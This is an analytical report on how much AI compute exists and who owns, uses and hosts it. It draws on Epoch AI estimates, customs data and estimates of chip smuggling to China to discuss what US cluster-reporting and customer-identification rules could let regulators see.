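If h is 50%, a 5% discount gives 0.975 / 0.95 = 1.026, and a 10% discount gives 0.95 / 0.90 = 1.056. A company that provided 21% of Nvidia's data-center revenue would therefore have received 21.6% to 22.2% of the chips.

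h is a share of chips, but the 50% that Nvidia discloses is a share of revenue. Redoing the algebra with a revenue share of 50% gives 1.026 and 1.053, so treating the two shares as equal makes little difference.

Another simplification, in how Epoch AI treats the slower chips that Nvidia designed for China, may matter more. American hyperscalers don't buy these chips, so Epoch applies their shares of Nvidia's data-center revenue only to Nvidia's other chips. But those shares are fractions of all data-center revenue, including sales to China. If the China chips brought in a tenth of that revenue, customers who provided 50% of the total would have provided about 56% of the rest. Epoch doesn't describe a correction for this, so it may be underestimating how many chips the hyperscalers bought in 2024. The effect would be smaller for 2025, when US restrictions halted sales of the H20.

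### CoreWeave as a worked example

For a few owners, researchers can do better than dividing up Nvidia's revenue. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, is a public company that does little besides rent out AI chips, and it has disclosed both its chip counts and its power capacity:

| End of year | Power capacity | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 70 MW | 53,000 (disclosed) |
| 2024 | 360 MW | 250,000 (disclosed) |
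| 2025 | 850 MW | about 497,000 (estimated) |

In 2024 CoreWeave added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts of power, or 1,472 watts per chip. Almost all of the chips were H100s and H200s, which each draw at most 700 watts. The other half of the power goes to the rest of the server and to networking equipment. Epoch AI calculated nearly the same figure, 1,454 watts per chip, from the specifications of an H100 server.

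For 2025, CoreWeave disclosed how much power it added but not how many chips it installed. It added 490 megawatts, enough for another 333,000 H100s, but it was mostly installing Blackwells, which need 2,080 to 2,258 watts each on the same basis. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling outside China, and that it installed them after a delay that shrank from about three months to about five weeks over the year. Under these assumptions, the 490 megawatts correspond to about 247,000 chips.

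These newer chips provide roughly 530,000 H100e. CoreWeave also owns about 249,000 older chips, which count as one H100e each, for a total of 781,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch's 90% interval is 758,000 to 805,000, far narrower than for most other owners.

CoreWeave's revenue can be used to check the estimate of its chip count. At $2 an hour, with customers renting 80% of the capacity, the older chips would earn about $3.5 billion a year. Epoch AI assumes $3 an hour for Blackwells, most of which arrived late in the year, and estimates $4.93 billion for the whole fleet. CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion. The two figures are close, but the estimate depends on round-number assumptions. If customers had rented 90% of the capacity, the same fleet would have earned about $5.5 billion. The check could probably catch a 30% error in the chip count, but not a 10% error.

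A second comparison uses the Abilene campus, which has about 864 H100e per megawatt. At that ratio, CoreWeave's 850 megawatts would power 734,000 H100e, 6% below the main estimate.

CoreWeave also owned chips that it hadn't yet plugged in. Epoch AI estimates these from the 60 to 80 megawatts of capacity that the company planned to open in early 2026, and raises CoreWeave's total to 852,000 H100e, or about 4% of the world's stock. Epoch AI describes the addition as 79,000 GPUs, but that capacity could power only about 27,000 to 37,000 Blackwells, so the 79,000 is probably in H100e.

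### The hyperscalers' share

The hyperscalers' share was 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, based on the combined estimates for all chipmakers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) ranks Google first with about 5 million H100e, most of it in TPUs. The figures below for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are also Epoch's, but were taken from longform.social, a site that reposts articles. The end-of-2025 shares are fractions of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by that date.

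| Owner | H100e, end of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 13% |
| Meta | about 2.3 million | 11% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% |
| *Five hyperscalers* | *about 14.2 million* | *71%* |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | just over 1 million | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
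| xAI | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Everyone else | about 3.4 million | 17% |

Google probably accounts for much of the rise in the hyperscalers' share since 2024. According to Epoch AI, Google's TPU fleet quadrupled during 2025, from 0.9 million to 3.7 million H100e, while the world's stock nearly tripled. Counting Meta's and Microsoft's in-house chips, which Epoch AI leaves out, would raise the hyperscalers' share slightly more.

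When Epoch AI first announced this finding in April 2026, it gave lower numbers. It put the five companies' share of the world's compute at "about two-thirds", up from about 60% at the start of 2024. The later numbers are most likely higher because Epoch corrected a double count. In the dataset's changelog, Epoch AI (2026) explains that until 15 April it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, so it counted them twice and overstated the world total by around a million H100e, or about 5%.

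Epoch doesn't link this correction to the hyperscalers' share, but the arithmetic is consistent with a link. The hyperscalers' 14.2 million H100e would be 68% of a world total of 21 million and 71% of 20 million. The announcement of the explorer, dated 6 April, now has "over 70%", presumably because Epoch updated the page. Over the two years, the share rose by about seven points in the original figures and by eight points in the corrected ones, so the trend is more reliable than the level.

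The effect of an error on the hyperscalers' share depends on which estimate is wrong. In January 2026, Epoch AI (2026) raised its estimate of TPU compute by 36% after experts advised that Google had switched to newer chips sooner than Epoch had assumed. If the TPU total for the end of 2025 were 36% too high, correcting it would lower Google's total by a million H100e, but the hyperscalers' share would fall only from 71% to about 69.5% because the world total would shrink too. Errors in dividing Nvidia's chips among buyers have a bigger effect. Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by then, so if the hyperscalers bought 55% of those instead of 60%, their share of the world's compute would fall by more than three points.

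### The "Other" category

Epoch AI estimates that about a quarter of Nvidia compute belongs to owners it can't break down further. It calculates this category, "Other", by subtracting the named owners' compute from the total, so any error in a named owner's estimate also affects "Other", as happened with Oracle.

Neoclouds such as Nebius, Nscale and Lambda may own most of this category. They are probably much smaller than CoreWeave, which has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the US and Europe combined. Other owners include companies that buy chips to run their own models and scientific institutions such as the US national laboratories. Tesla, one of the few owners with a published number, disclosed 120,000 H100e of training capacity in September 2025, less than 4% of the category.

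Nvidia also reports sales for "sovereign AI", its marketing term for projects that foreign governments promote to build up their countries' AI capacity. These sales made up 15% of its data-center revenue in 2025. Epoch AI thinks that companies own most of the chips in these projects, and many of those companies are probably neoclouds based outside the US. Adding the 15% to an estimate for neoclouds would therefore probably count many chips twice. Nvidia has named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK as the main countries where its sovereign AI customers are based.

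Smuggled chips also come from the "Other" category, because Epoch AI assumes that none of the chips it assigns to hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI ended up in China illegally. The 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e that it estimates were smuggled would make up between a tenth and a half of the category.

"Other" holds only about 17% of the world's compute, but it should worry a regulator more than that share suggests, because nobody has published a list of the companies in it and it appears to be growing quickly. The 138% growth in Nvidia's sales to customers other than hyperscalers isn't a direct measure of growth in "Other", since it includes sales to CoreWeave and xAI. Still, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, whom Tunguz quotes, attributed the growth to "AI natives, enterprises, and sovereign customers". Large orders from hyperscalers could reverse the trend. CIO Dive reports that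 Nvidia and Amazon have announced plans to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs in Amazon's data centers.

### Rented and in-house compute

Only the part of their 71% that hyperscalers rent out could fall under a KYC rule. They use the rest for their own AI labs and for products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI says it isn't clear which of the three uses is largest.

Meta was using all of its 2.3 million H100e in-house at the end of 2025, though it was considering selling some capacity from 2026. Google's one useful disclosure came from its chief financial officer, who said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025 and just over half would in 2026. Epoch AI points out that it isn't clear whether she was measuring power, money or operations.

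These facts imply that the hyperscalers rent out at most 9.4 million H100e, or 47% of the world's stock. That figure is their total of 14.2 million minus all of Meta's chips and half of Google's, and it assumes that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle rent out every chip they own.

The real figure must be lower because Google Cloud's half includes the chips that run Gemini, Google's own AI model, for businesses. These businesses are Google's customers, but Google controls the chips and the model, so a rule about renting out compute might not apply. Epoch AI guesses that Gemini and other in-house models use about 35% of Google Cloud's AI compute, with a range of 20% to 60%. Removing that 35% lowers the limit from 47% to about 43%. Microsoft and Amazon also have AI labs, but Epoch knows little about the labs' size. If each company kept a quarter of its chips for itself, the limit would fall to about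 35%.

The hyperscalers may rent out only about half of the compute they own. Neoclouds make up some of the difference, and CoreWeave alone would add four percentage points.

The customer that a neocloud identifies may be another cloud company. One customer provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and Epoch AI is almost certain that it was Microsoft, which rents some of its compute from neoclouds and passes it on to its own customers. If so, a customer check on most of CoreWeave's business that year would have identified only Microsoft, and a regulator would have had to ask Microsoft who was using the chips.

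It can also be hard to tell which company does what at a single site. At Abilene, Oracle reportedly buys the chips, the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own at least part of the site, and OpenAI uses the compute without owning any of it. Data on chip ownership would list Oracle, and a building permit might name Crusoe.

### How much the leading developers use

The most detailed public estimates of use come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), released in September. It covers five American developers, which Epoch believes had more compute than any others:

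| Developer | H100e in use, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Main source of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | in-house |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | in-house |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | in-house |

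The five add up to about 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of the world's working compute if chips take one quarter to install and 51% if they take two. Epoch AI concludes that the five probably used less than half of that working compute. The rest goes to smaller developers, companies running freely available models, and uses such as recommending videos or generating images.

Dividing these numbers by the ownership figures would be a mistake, because the ownership figures include chips that aren't running yet. Google owned about 5 million H100e, for instance, but Epoch AI thinks only about 3.4 million were running.

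The quality of the evidence varies a lot. OpenAI disclosed its own power capacity, but for Anthropic, Epoch AI relies on a leaked OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch assumes that about half of this powered Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide fewer operations per watt than Anthropic's other chips. At an average of 865 H100e per megawatt, Anthropic's estimated total is 1.19 million H100e.

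OpenAI competes with Anthropic, so it may not be a neutral source. Anthropic's reported spending on cloud compute in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, whereas the memo put Anthropic's power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. The difference may be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or pays less per chip. Amazon's campus in Indiana held about 470,000 H100e, which Epoch presumes were mainly for Anthropic, and this suggests that the memo's estimate isn't far off.

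Epoch AI has to guess how Google and Meta divide their chips between their AI labs and other uses. It assumes that Google DeepMind's models account for 35% of the half of Google's chips that goes to Google Cloud and 57% of the other half. This averages to 46% of Google's 3.4 million working H100e, or about 1.58 million. Meta also uses chips to recommend posts and advertisements. A few analysts have put its AI lab's share at around half, and Epoch uses a range of 33% to 80%. Epoch calls this range "vibe-sy", and it does seem to be based largely on intuition.

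Together, the five developers rent about half of the compute they use. That half consists of OpenAI's and Anthropic's fleets and the small amount that Google, Meta and SpaceX rent. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule could in principle reveal who uses the rented compute, but not who uses the compute that Google, Meta and SpaceX own.

Microsoft uses its own chips to sell access to OpenAI's models, and this may take up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's entire fleet. Epoch AI leaves this compute out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI neither pays for it nor controls it. But it includes similar compute in Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for the chips that Amazon and Google use to sell access to its models. A regulator would need to decide whether the user of such a chip is the company that developed the model, the cloud company that runs it, or the business that sends it questions.

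### Changes during 2026

Compute can switch between in-house and rented use without any chips moving. Until May 2026, SpaceX used all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis that holds about 280,000 H100e, for its own AI lab. It then rented the entire facility and part of the neighboring Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. According to Epoch AI, SpaceX also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from October 2026 to Google, which is itself one of the world's largest cloud companies.

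Anthropic is also buying its own chips. It ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs from Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026. Epoch AI expects it to receive around 600,000 of them in 2026, or 10% to 20% of the year's production. At 2.3 H100e each, they would provide about 1.4 million H100e, more than all the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025. Anthropic would not be a cloud customer for these chips if it operated them itself. The purchase would also make it a major chip owner, so assigning every TPU to Google would no longer be accurate.

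Whether OpenAI and Anthropic rent or buy their chips will matter more as they grow. Epoch AI estimates that together they used 15% to 20% of the world's working compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, a 20% share would double in two and a half years. A KYC rule would cover a growing part of the world's AI compute as long as they rent, but that part could shrink if they buy their own chips, even as they use more compute.

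## Where the chips are, and the chips official records miss

A list of chip owners doesn't show which countries the chips are in, and Nvidia's accounts don't help much either. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* explains that Nvidia now reports revenue by the customer's billing location. A server that a Singapore company pays for and installs in Malaysia therefore counts as revenue from Singapore. To locate the chips, researchers have to track shipments, and customs offices keep the most complete records of those.

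### From customs records to national shares

Epoch AI launched its AI Chip Imports explorer in October 2026. The database combines customs records with data on domestic production to estimate where AI chips have gone, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. This is feasible because companies in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*), so most chips cross at least one border on the way to a data center.

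Customs offices sort goods by numerical codes that most countries share. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Nvidia classifies complete AI servers under 8471.50 and separate accelerators under 8473.30. Neither code is reserved for AI chips. The broader heading 8471 also covers laptops, and Taiwan's public trade database reports exports only by heading.

Sometimes the trend suggests which goods were shipped. Taiwan's exports to Malaysia under heading 8471 rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $402 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025. Laptops can't plausibly explain a 550-fold increase in two years, so most of the later shipments were probably servers. But the code alone doesn't show how many of those servers contained AI chips.

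The next step is to turn dollars into compute. With the Nvidia prices from the worked example for fiscal 2025, $1 billion buys very different amounts:

| Chip | Assumed price | Chips per $1 billion | H100e per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | $12,200 | 82,000 | 12,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $28,200 | 35,000 | 35,000 |
| B200 | $37,000 | 27,000 | 68,000 |

The $1.87 billion of goods that Taiwan shipped to Malaysia in March 2025 would amount to about 66,000 H100e if the chips were all Hopper and 128,000 if they were all Blackwell. The real amount would be somewhat lower, because the customs value covers the whole server. Assuming the wrong mix of chips also distorts comparisons between countries. If American buyers get the newest chips first, a researcher who applied one average price to every country would underestimate the United States' compute and overestimate China's.

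Re-exports can also cause double counting. Suppose Taiwan ships $1 billion of servers to Malaysia, and a Malaysian company sends $300 million of them on to Thailand. Adding up every country's imports gives $1.3 billion for $1 billion of servers. Subtracting Malaysia's re-exports corrects the total only if Malaysian customs recorded the second shipment. Some chips also make extra trips before they reach a customer. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* notes that a chip may go through several rounds of testing, sometimes in more than one place.

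Trade figures can look odd even when nobody has falsified them. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025) points out that South Korea, one of the world's most important chipmakers, imports more semiconductors from the United States than it exports there.

Customs records miss chips that never leave the country where they were made, so the explorer also needs production data. This omission matters most for China. Epoch and Bernstein disagree about Huawei's 2025 output, but the effect on China's share is modest because the gap between their counts is about 0.4% of the world's stock in mid-2026.

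False paperwork is harder to correct for. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 30 AI servers worth about $12 million that were declared as electric components (Associated Press, *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls*, 2026). A researcher looking under the codes for computers would not have found them.

Chips can also spend a long time in storage on the way from one country to another. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China. If the report is right, none of those chips were running, and they make up nearly 2% of the world's mid-2026 stock, so China's share depends noticeably on whether it includes Hong Kong.

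Customs records can be used without locating individual sites. The main alternative is to find the sites and add them up, which works badly for China. The Federal Reserve (2026) charted Epoch's data on large clusters and treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound because they included only verified systems.

### The shares

Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share of new AI compute was 60% to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces Epoch's results.

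These yearly figures fit the total. Epoch's sales data imply that about 7 million H100e were sold by the end of 2024, 13 million in 2025, and roughly 13 million in the first half of 2026. Weighting the yearly shares by those amounts gives 72%. The agreement shows that the newsletter copied the series correctly and that Epoch's two datasets are compatible, but it is not evidence that the customs data are right.

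The same weighting puts the American share at about 68% at the end of 2025. 何 mentions an earlier Epoch estimate of about 75% for that date. The earlier estimate covers "frontier" computing capacity, so it may leave out older or smaller installations, but a seven-point difference is reason to treat all of these shares as approximate.

Compute outside the United States grew from about 6 million H100e at the end of 2025 to about 9 million in mid-2026, even as the American share of the world total rose. A US agency that could see only domestic sites would be observing a larger fraction of the world's compute, while the amount it couldn't see grew by nearly half.

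China received about 18% of the world's AI chips by number over the period, nearly twice its share of compute. The average chip in China therefore provided about half as much compute as the average chip elsewhere. According to 何, Epoch says this is because China relies more on slower chip models, partly because of export controls. A registry that counted chips instead of operations would make China's share of compute look much larger than it is.

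Researchers at Oxford have instead studied where chips are by counting the cloud regions that offer AI accelerators. A cloud region is a group of data centers that a provider sells under one place name, such as "Frankfurt" or "Singapore". Providers advertise their regions, so the count doesn't depend on prices or trade codes. It also links named companies to countries, which helps officials know whom to ask about customers.

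The region count is a good guide to which countries have any rentable AI compute within their borders, but a poor guide to how much they have, because a region with 500 AI chips counts the same as one with 100,000. A country with three small regions would rank above a country with one enormous one. The count also leaves out sites that sell nothing to the public, including everything Meta owned in 2025 and SpaceX's Colossus 1.

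### One chip, three countries

Megaspeed is a cloud company based in Singapore. Its subsidiary Speedmatrix rents space in Malaysian data centers, and news reports allege that Chinese customers used computing capacity from companies like it. If so, customs data would assign the chips to Malaysia, a list of owners to Singapore, and a list of users to China.

Each government could see only part of this. Malaysian officials can enter the building, but Malaysia doesn't require data centers to disclose their end users, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Malaysia also didn't require a licence to import AI chips. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the country's trade minister was still urging Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its customer checks.

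Singapore can investigate Megaspeed and prosecute fraud, but it doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. The United States has authority over Nvidia's exports. Singapore complained that it had received little help from its American counterparts in a 2025 investigation of the company, while Malaysia said neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request. Much of the relevant information probably existed, but no single regulator had it.

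The same split between territory and headquarters appears across the AI industry. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records which countries are linked to each. Swiss companies are linked to nine elements, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies are linked to one element, while four have activity in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of link is enough to show that a government has control.

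Comparing the ownership and import data gives a rough minimum for how much American-owned compute is abroad. The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI held about 78% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, while only about 68% had gone to the United States. Even if these companies owned every AI chip in the United States, they would still have a tenth of the world's stock, or 2 million H100e, in other countries. The true amount is probably larger, because universities, Tesla and others also own chips in the United States. However, the minimum is the difference between two uncertain estimates, and it falls to 3% if the US share is 75%, Epoch's earlier figure.

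A US law would cover these chips if it applied to American companies, but not if it applied only to sites in the United States. The host government could cover them with a law that applies to sites in its territory, but a law limited to its own companies would miss them.

### How many chips smugglers have moved to China

Smuggling doesn't change the world total, because the chipmaker has already booked the sale, but it leaves chips recorded in the wrong country and under the wrong owner. A server rack with 72 Blackwell chips turned up in a Shanghai data center in 2026. Its assembler, Gigabyte, traced the serial numbers to a sample unit it had legally delivered to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Gigabyte said it had obtained the export permits and a signed promise not to resell to restricted destinations. Every official record would have placed the rack in Malaysia until it was found.

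Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100e to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of the compute in China. The report makes one estimate from evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and another from evidence of the market for them inside China. The two estimates should agree, because each smuggled chip has to be diverted and then resold.

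**Diversion.** Epoch collected allegations from indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025. The alleged diversions total about 282,000 H100e, and two cases account for nearly 90% of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, which Epoch converts to 141,000 H100e. In the other, Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch counts the missing 50,000 as 111,000 H100e, assuming most were B200s.

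Neither case establishes how many chips reached China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth of servers did, though other passages suggest that at least half of the total did. Epoch's estimate for that case ranges from $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion, and its range for Megaspeed starts at zero.

Epoch then adjusts for inaccurate allegations and for smuggling that nobody has detected. A simplified version shows how much depends on the second adjustment. Suppose three-quarters of the Supermicro chips and half of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China, along with everything in the smaller cases. That makes about 191,000 H100e. Epoch's median for the accuracy of reporting is 80%, which leaves 153,000. If investigators have detected a quarter of all smuggling, the true amount is:

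153,000 / 0.25 = about 610,000 H100e

The estimate is 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10% and 190,000 at 80%. Epoch's full simulation of the diversion side gives a median of 530,000 and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so uncertainty about the detection rate alone could produce almost the whole spread.

That rate is an educated guess. Epoch's median of about 25% draws on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Epoch argues that detection should be easier for chips than for some other illicit goods, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. Its upper estimate is 80% in the main text but 60% in a note, and the choice between them changes the low end of the simplified calculation by about 60,000 H100e.

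The other estimate, based on resale, multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell restricted chips. For that year, Epoch uses ranges of 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. The geometric means of the endpoints are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips per seller, which gives about 118,000 chips. Epoch thinks about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the 2024 estimate to 144,000.

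Volume per seller is the most uncertain estimate, with a range that spans a factor of nearly 60. Many sellers told reporters they handled dozens of chips at a time, while one described a single order for 2,000. For 2025, Epoch widens its estimate of the number of sellers to between 20 and 200 because reporters published fewer counts that year. It also allows for much bigger sellers between April and July, when the US had halted sales of the H20. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips in those months.

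The resale side gives a median of about 700,000 H100e and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch combines the two sides by averaging random draws from each distribution, giving diversion more weight. Averaging makes the interval narrower than either original, which is justified only if the errors on the two sides are largely unrelated. They may be related, because several cases appear in both sets of evidence and both sides rely on some of the same journalism. The combined lower bound of 290,000 is probably less secure than it looks, because the diversion model alone allows for 180,000.

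### Earlier estimates and newer allegations

Epoch took the resale method from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who made the best-known earlier estimate for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS had thought in late 2023 that smuggling was fairly small but expected it to grow. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* argues that detailed data on the subject is hard to collect under existing laws. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk later extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. Epoch compares the three:

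| Estimate (90% interval) | Chips, 2024 | H100e, 2024 | H100e, 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | |
| ChinaTalk | | | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates are closer in number of chips than in H100e because they are based on different mixes of smuggled chips. Epoch assumes that 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were Hoppers, compared with about 67% for CNAS. For 2025, Epoch assumes that about half were Blackwells, citing reports that the B200 was the most popular chip on the Chinese market. The agreement between the three estimates adds little confidence, since the two later ones use parts of the CNAS estimate.

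The Information, a technology news site, made a larger allegation after Epoch's report. It said that a network of companies had moved around 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, to China. Reuters could not verify this, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. The Information linked Megaspeed to the network, so some of the chips may already be in Epoch's database. But The Information described the chips as H100s, H200s and A100s, while Epoch assumes that most of Megaspeed's missing chips were Blackwells.

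If the allegation is true, it would mainly make the low end of Epoch's range less plausible and imply a higher detection rate than before. Epoch already assumed in its median estimate that most smuggling had escaped notice, and the 240,000 chips may be part of what was missed. It would be a mistake to add them to Epoch's list and divide by 25% again, which would nearly double the estimate.

Shipment records alone reveal very little. C4ADS, an American nonprofit that studies illicit networks, searched transactions from 2022 to 2025 and found $13.4 million of Nvidia chips moving through Southeast Asian countries and India in a suspicious pattern, about half a percent of the value in the Supermicro case. C4ADS counted only transactions that explicitly mentioned the chips, and smugglers have strong reason not to mention them.

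### The mismatch in trade with Malaysia

Two customs offices should record the same shipment, one as an export and the other as an import. Comparing their records is a way to check for smuggling without relying on indictments or what sellers tell journalists. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

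If smuggling were the cause, the Chinese figure would likely be the higher one, because selling export-controlled chips is legal in China and an importer there has less to hide than an exporter in Malaysia.

The missing $3.2 billion would be about 180,000 H100e at Epoch's ratio of 56,000 H100e per billion dollars for the Supermicro servers. But smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so if importers declared what they paid, the gap would be only 90,000 to 120,000 H100e. That range is well within Epoch's estimate for all routes, though it would also be consistent with a considerably lower estimate.

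The difference could also have innocent explanations. Importing countries generally record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going next. A server made in Malaysia and sold through a distributor in Hong Kong could therefore appear as a Chinese import from Malaysia but as a Malaysian export to Hong Kong. Goods that only pass through a free-trade zone may not enter a country's export figures. The two customs offices may use different codes for the same machine, and some of the servers may have contained no restricted chips. Freight and insurance, which import values usually include, add only a few percent and can't explain a sixfold difference.

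The country-of-origin rule also complicates the smuggling explanation. Under it, a server assembled in Taiwan and rerouted through Malaysia should count as a Taiwanese import when it reaches China. So either importers declared Malaysia as the origin anyway, or much of the $3.8 billion was equipment made in Malaysia.

Data from the years before the export controls could help tell these explanations apart. A proportionally similar gap in 2021 would suggest ordinary bookkeeping differences, while a gap that opened as the controls tightened would be much better evidence of smuggling. A change in the pattern after July 2025, when Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips, would also be informative.

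### Compute that Chinese firms rent abroad

Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without moving them. In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models in data centers there and take the models home. Fortune (2025), relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, says the Malaysian government was checking the report. Customs records of chips would show nothing unusual, because the chips stayed where the records placed them.

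ChinaTalk estimates that foreign clouds supply two-fifths of China's AI compute. It doesn't show the calculation, but the estimate probably comes from its earlier count of 2.8 million H100e for China, which included remote access. Two-fifths of that total is about 1.1 million H100e. The other 1.7 million is roughly the sum of the 1.2 million that China bought legally or made itself, according to Epoch's figures, and the 452,000 that ChinaTalk's analyst thought smugglers had brought in.

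If that is right, China's share of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 depends heavily on what the share includes:

| What counts as Chinese compute | H100e | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and domestic production | about 1.2 million | 6% |
| Also smuggled chips (Epoch AI's median) | about 1.9 million | 9% |
| Also compute rented abroad (ChinaTalk) | about 3.0 million | 15% |

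The explorer's figure of about 10% is closest to the second row, so it may include many of the smuggled chips, perhaps through Chinese import records. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the figure covers a later period. It shouldn't include the rented compute in the third row, because it measures where chips are located.

The rental estimate has less evidence behind it than the smuggling estimate. ChinaTalk separately estimates demand at 1.9 to 5.6 million H100e, a range too wide to confirm the rental estimate. Subtracting the 1.7 million H100e inside China leaves 0.2 to 3.9 million for rentals.

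Malaysia, the best-documented location, offers a partial test. The Straits Times reports that people in the industry estimate about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-center capacity serves the Chinese market. At about 900 H100e per megawatt, roughly the ratio for OpenAI's fleet, those 700 megawatts could run about 630,000 H100e. That would be more than half of ChinaTalk's total, but it assumes that all of the capacity powers AI chips, and some of it surely powers ordinary servers. The estimate of one-half may also come from Nvidia's requirement that its cloud partners limit Chinese business to 49% of their services, rather than from a measurement.

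Trade data make the total look possible. Taiwan shipped about $6.45 billion of computing hardware to Malaysia in the first four months of 2025. If this was all AI servers, it would be 230,000 to 440,000 H100e, depending on the mix of chips. Malaysia could therefore have received enough for large Chinese rentals within a year. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told ChinaTalk that four Southeast Asian countries import unusually large amounts of AI chips for the size of their economies. He ranks Singapore third in the world, followed by Malaysia and Thailand, with Indonesia eighth, and takes this as a sign that they replaced China as a destination. But a small country that hosts data centers for a whole region would also rank high, and the ranking doesn't separate rented chips from smuggled ones.

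However, 1.1 million H100e would be about a quarter of AI compute outside the United States and China at the end of 2025. The rest would have to cover everyone else in Europe, the Gulf, Japan, India and Southeast Asia, as well as American hyperscalers' foreign sites. This is possible, especially since Chinese companies may also rent compute in the United States, but such a large share suggests that the estimate is more likely too high than too low. If the true amount were half as large, foreign clouds would supply under a quarter of China's compute instead of two-fifths.

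These rentals may also move to the United States. McGuire points out that the US rule of November 2026 doesn't apply to renting out chips inside the country, and he expects Chinese customers to move from Malaysia to Northern Virginia. The American share of the world's AI compute could then rise further, with more of that share serving users in China.

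## What reporting and customer-identification rules let regulators see

The United States has tried to observe AI compute directly by asking owners to report large clusters and cloud providers to identify their customers. Neither requirement had become a binding regulation when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The binding rule is the remote-access rule of November 2026, which is an export control. It requires companies to collect a good deal of information about who rents AI chips abroad, but they report only part of it to the government.

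### Cluster reporting

In September 2024, BIS proposed a regulation to carry out the cluster-reporting duty in Executive Order 14110. The text in the Federal Register (2024) defines a large cluster as one with a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training and machines connected "transitively" by links of more than 300 gigabits per second. Two machines therefore belong to the same cluster if a chain of fast links joins them, even if no cable connects them directly.

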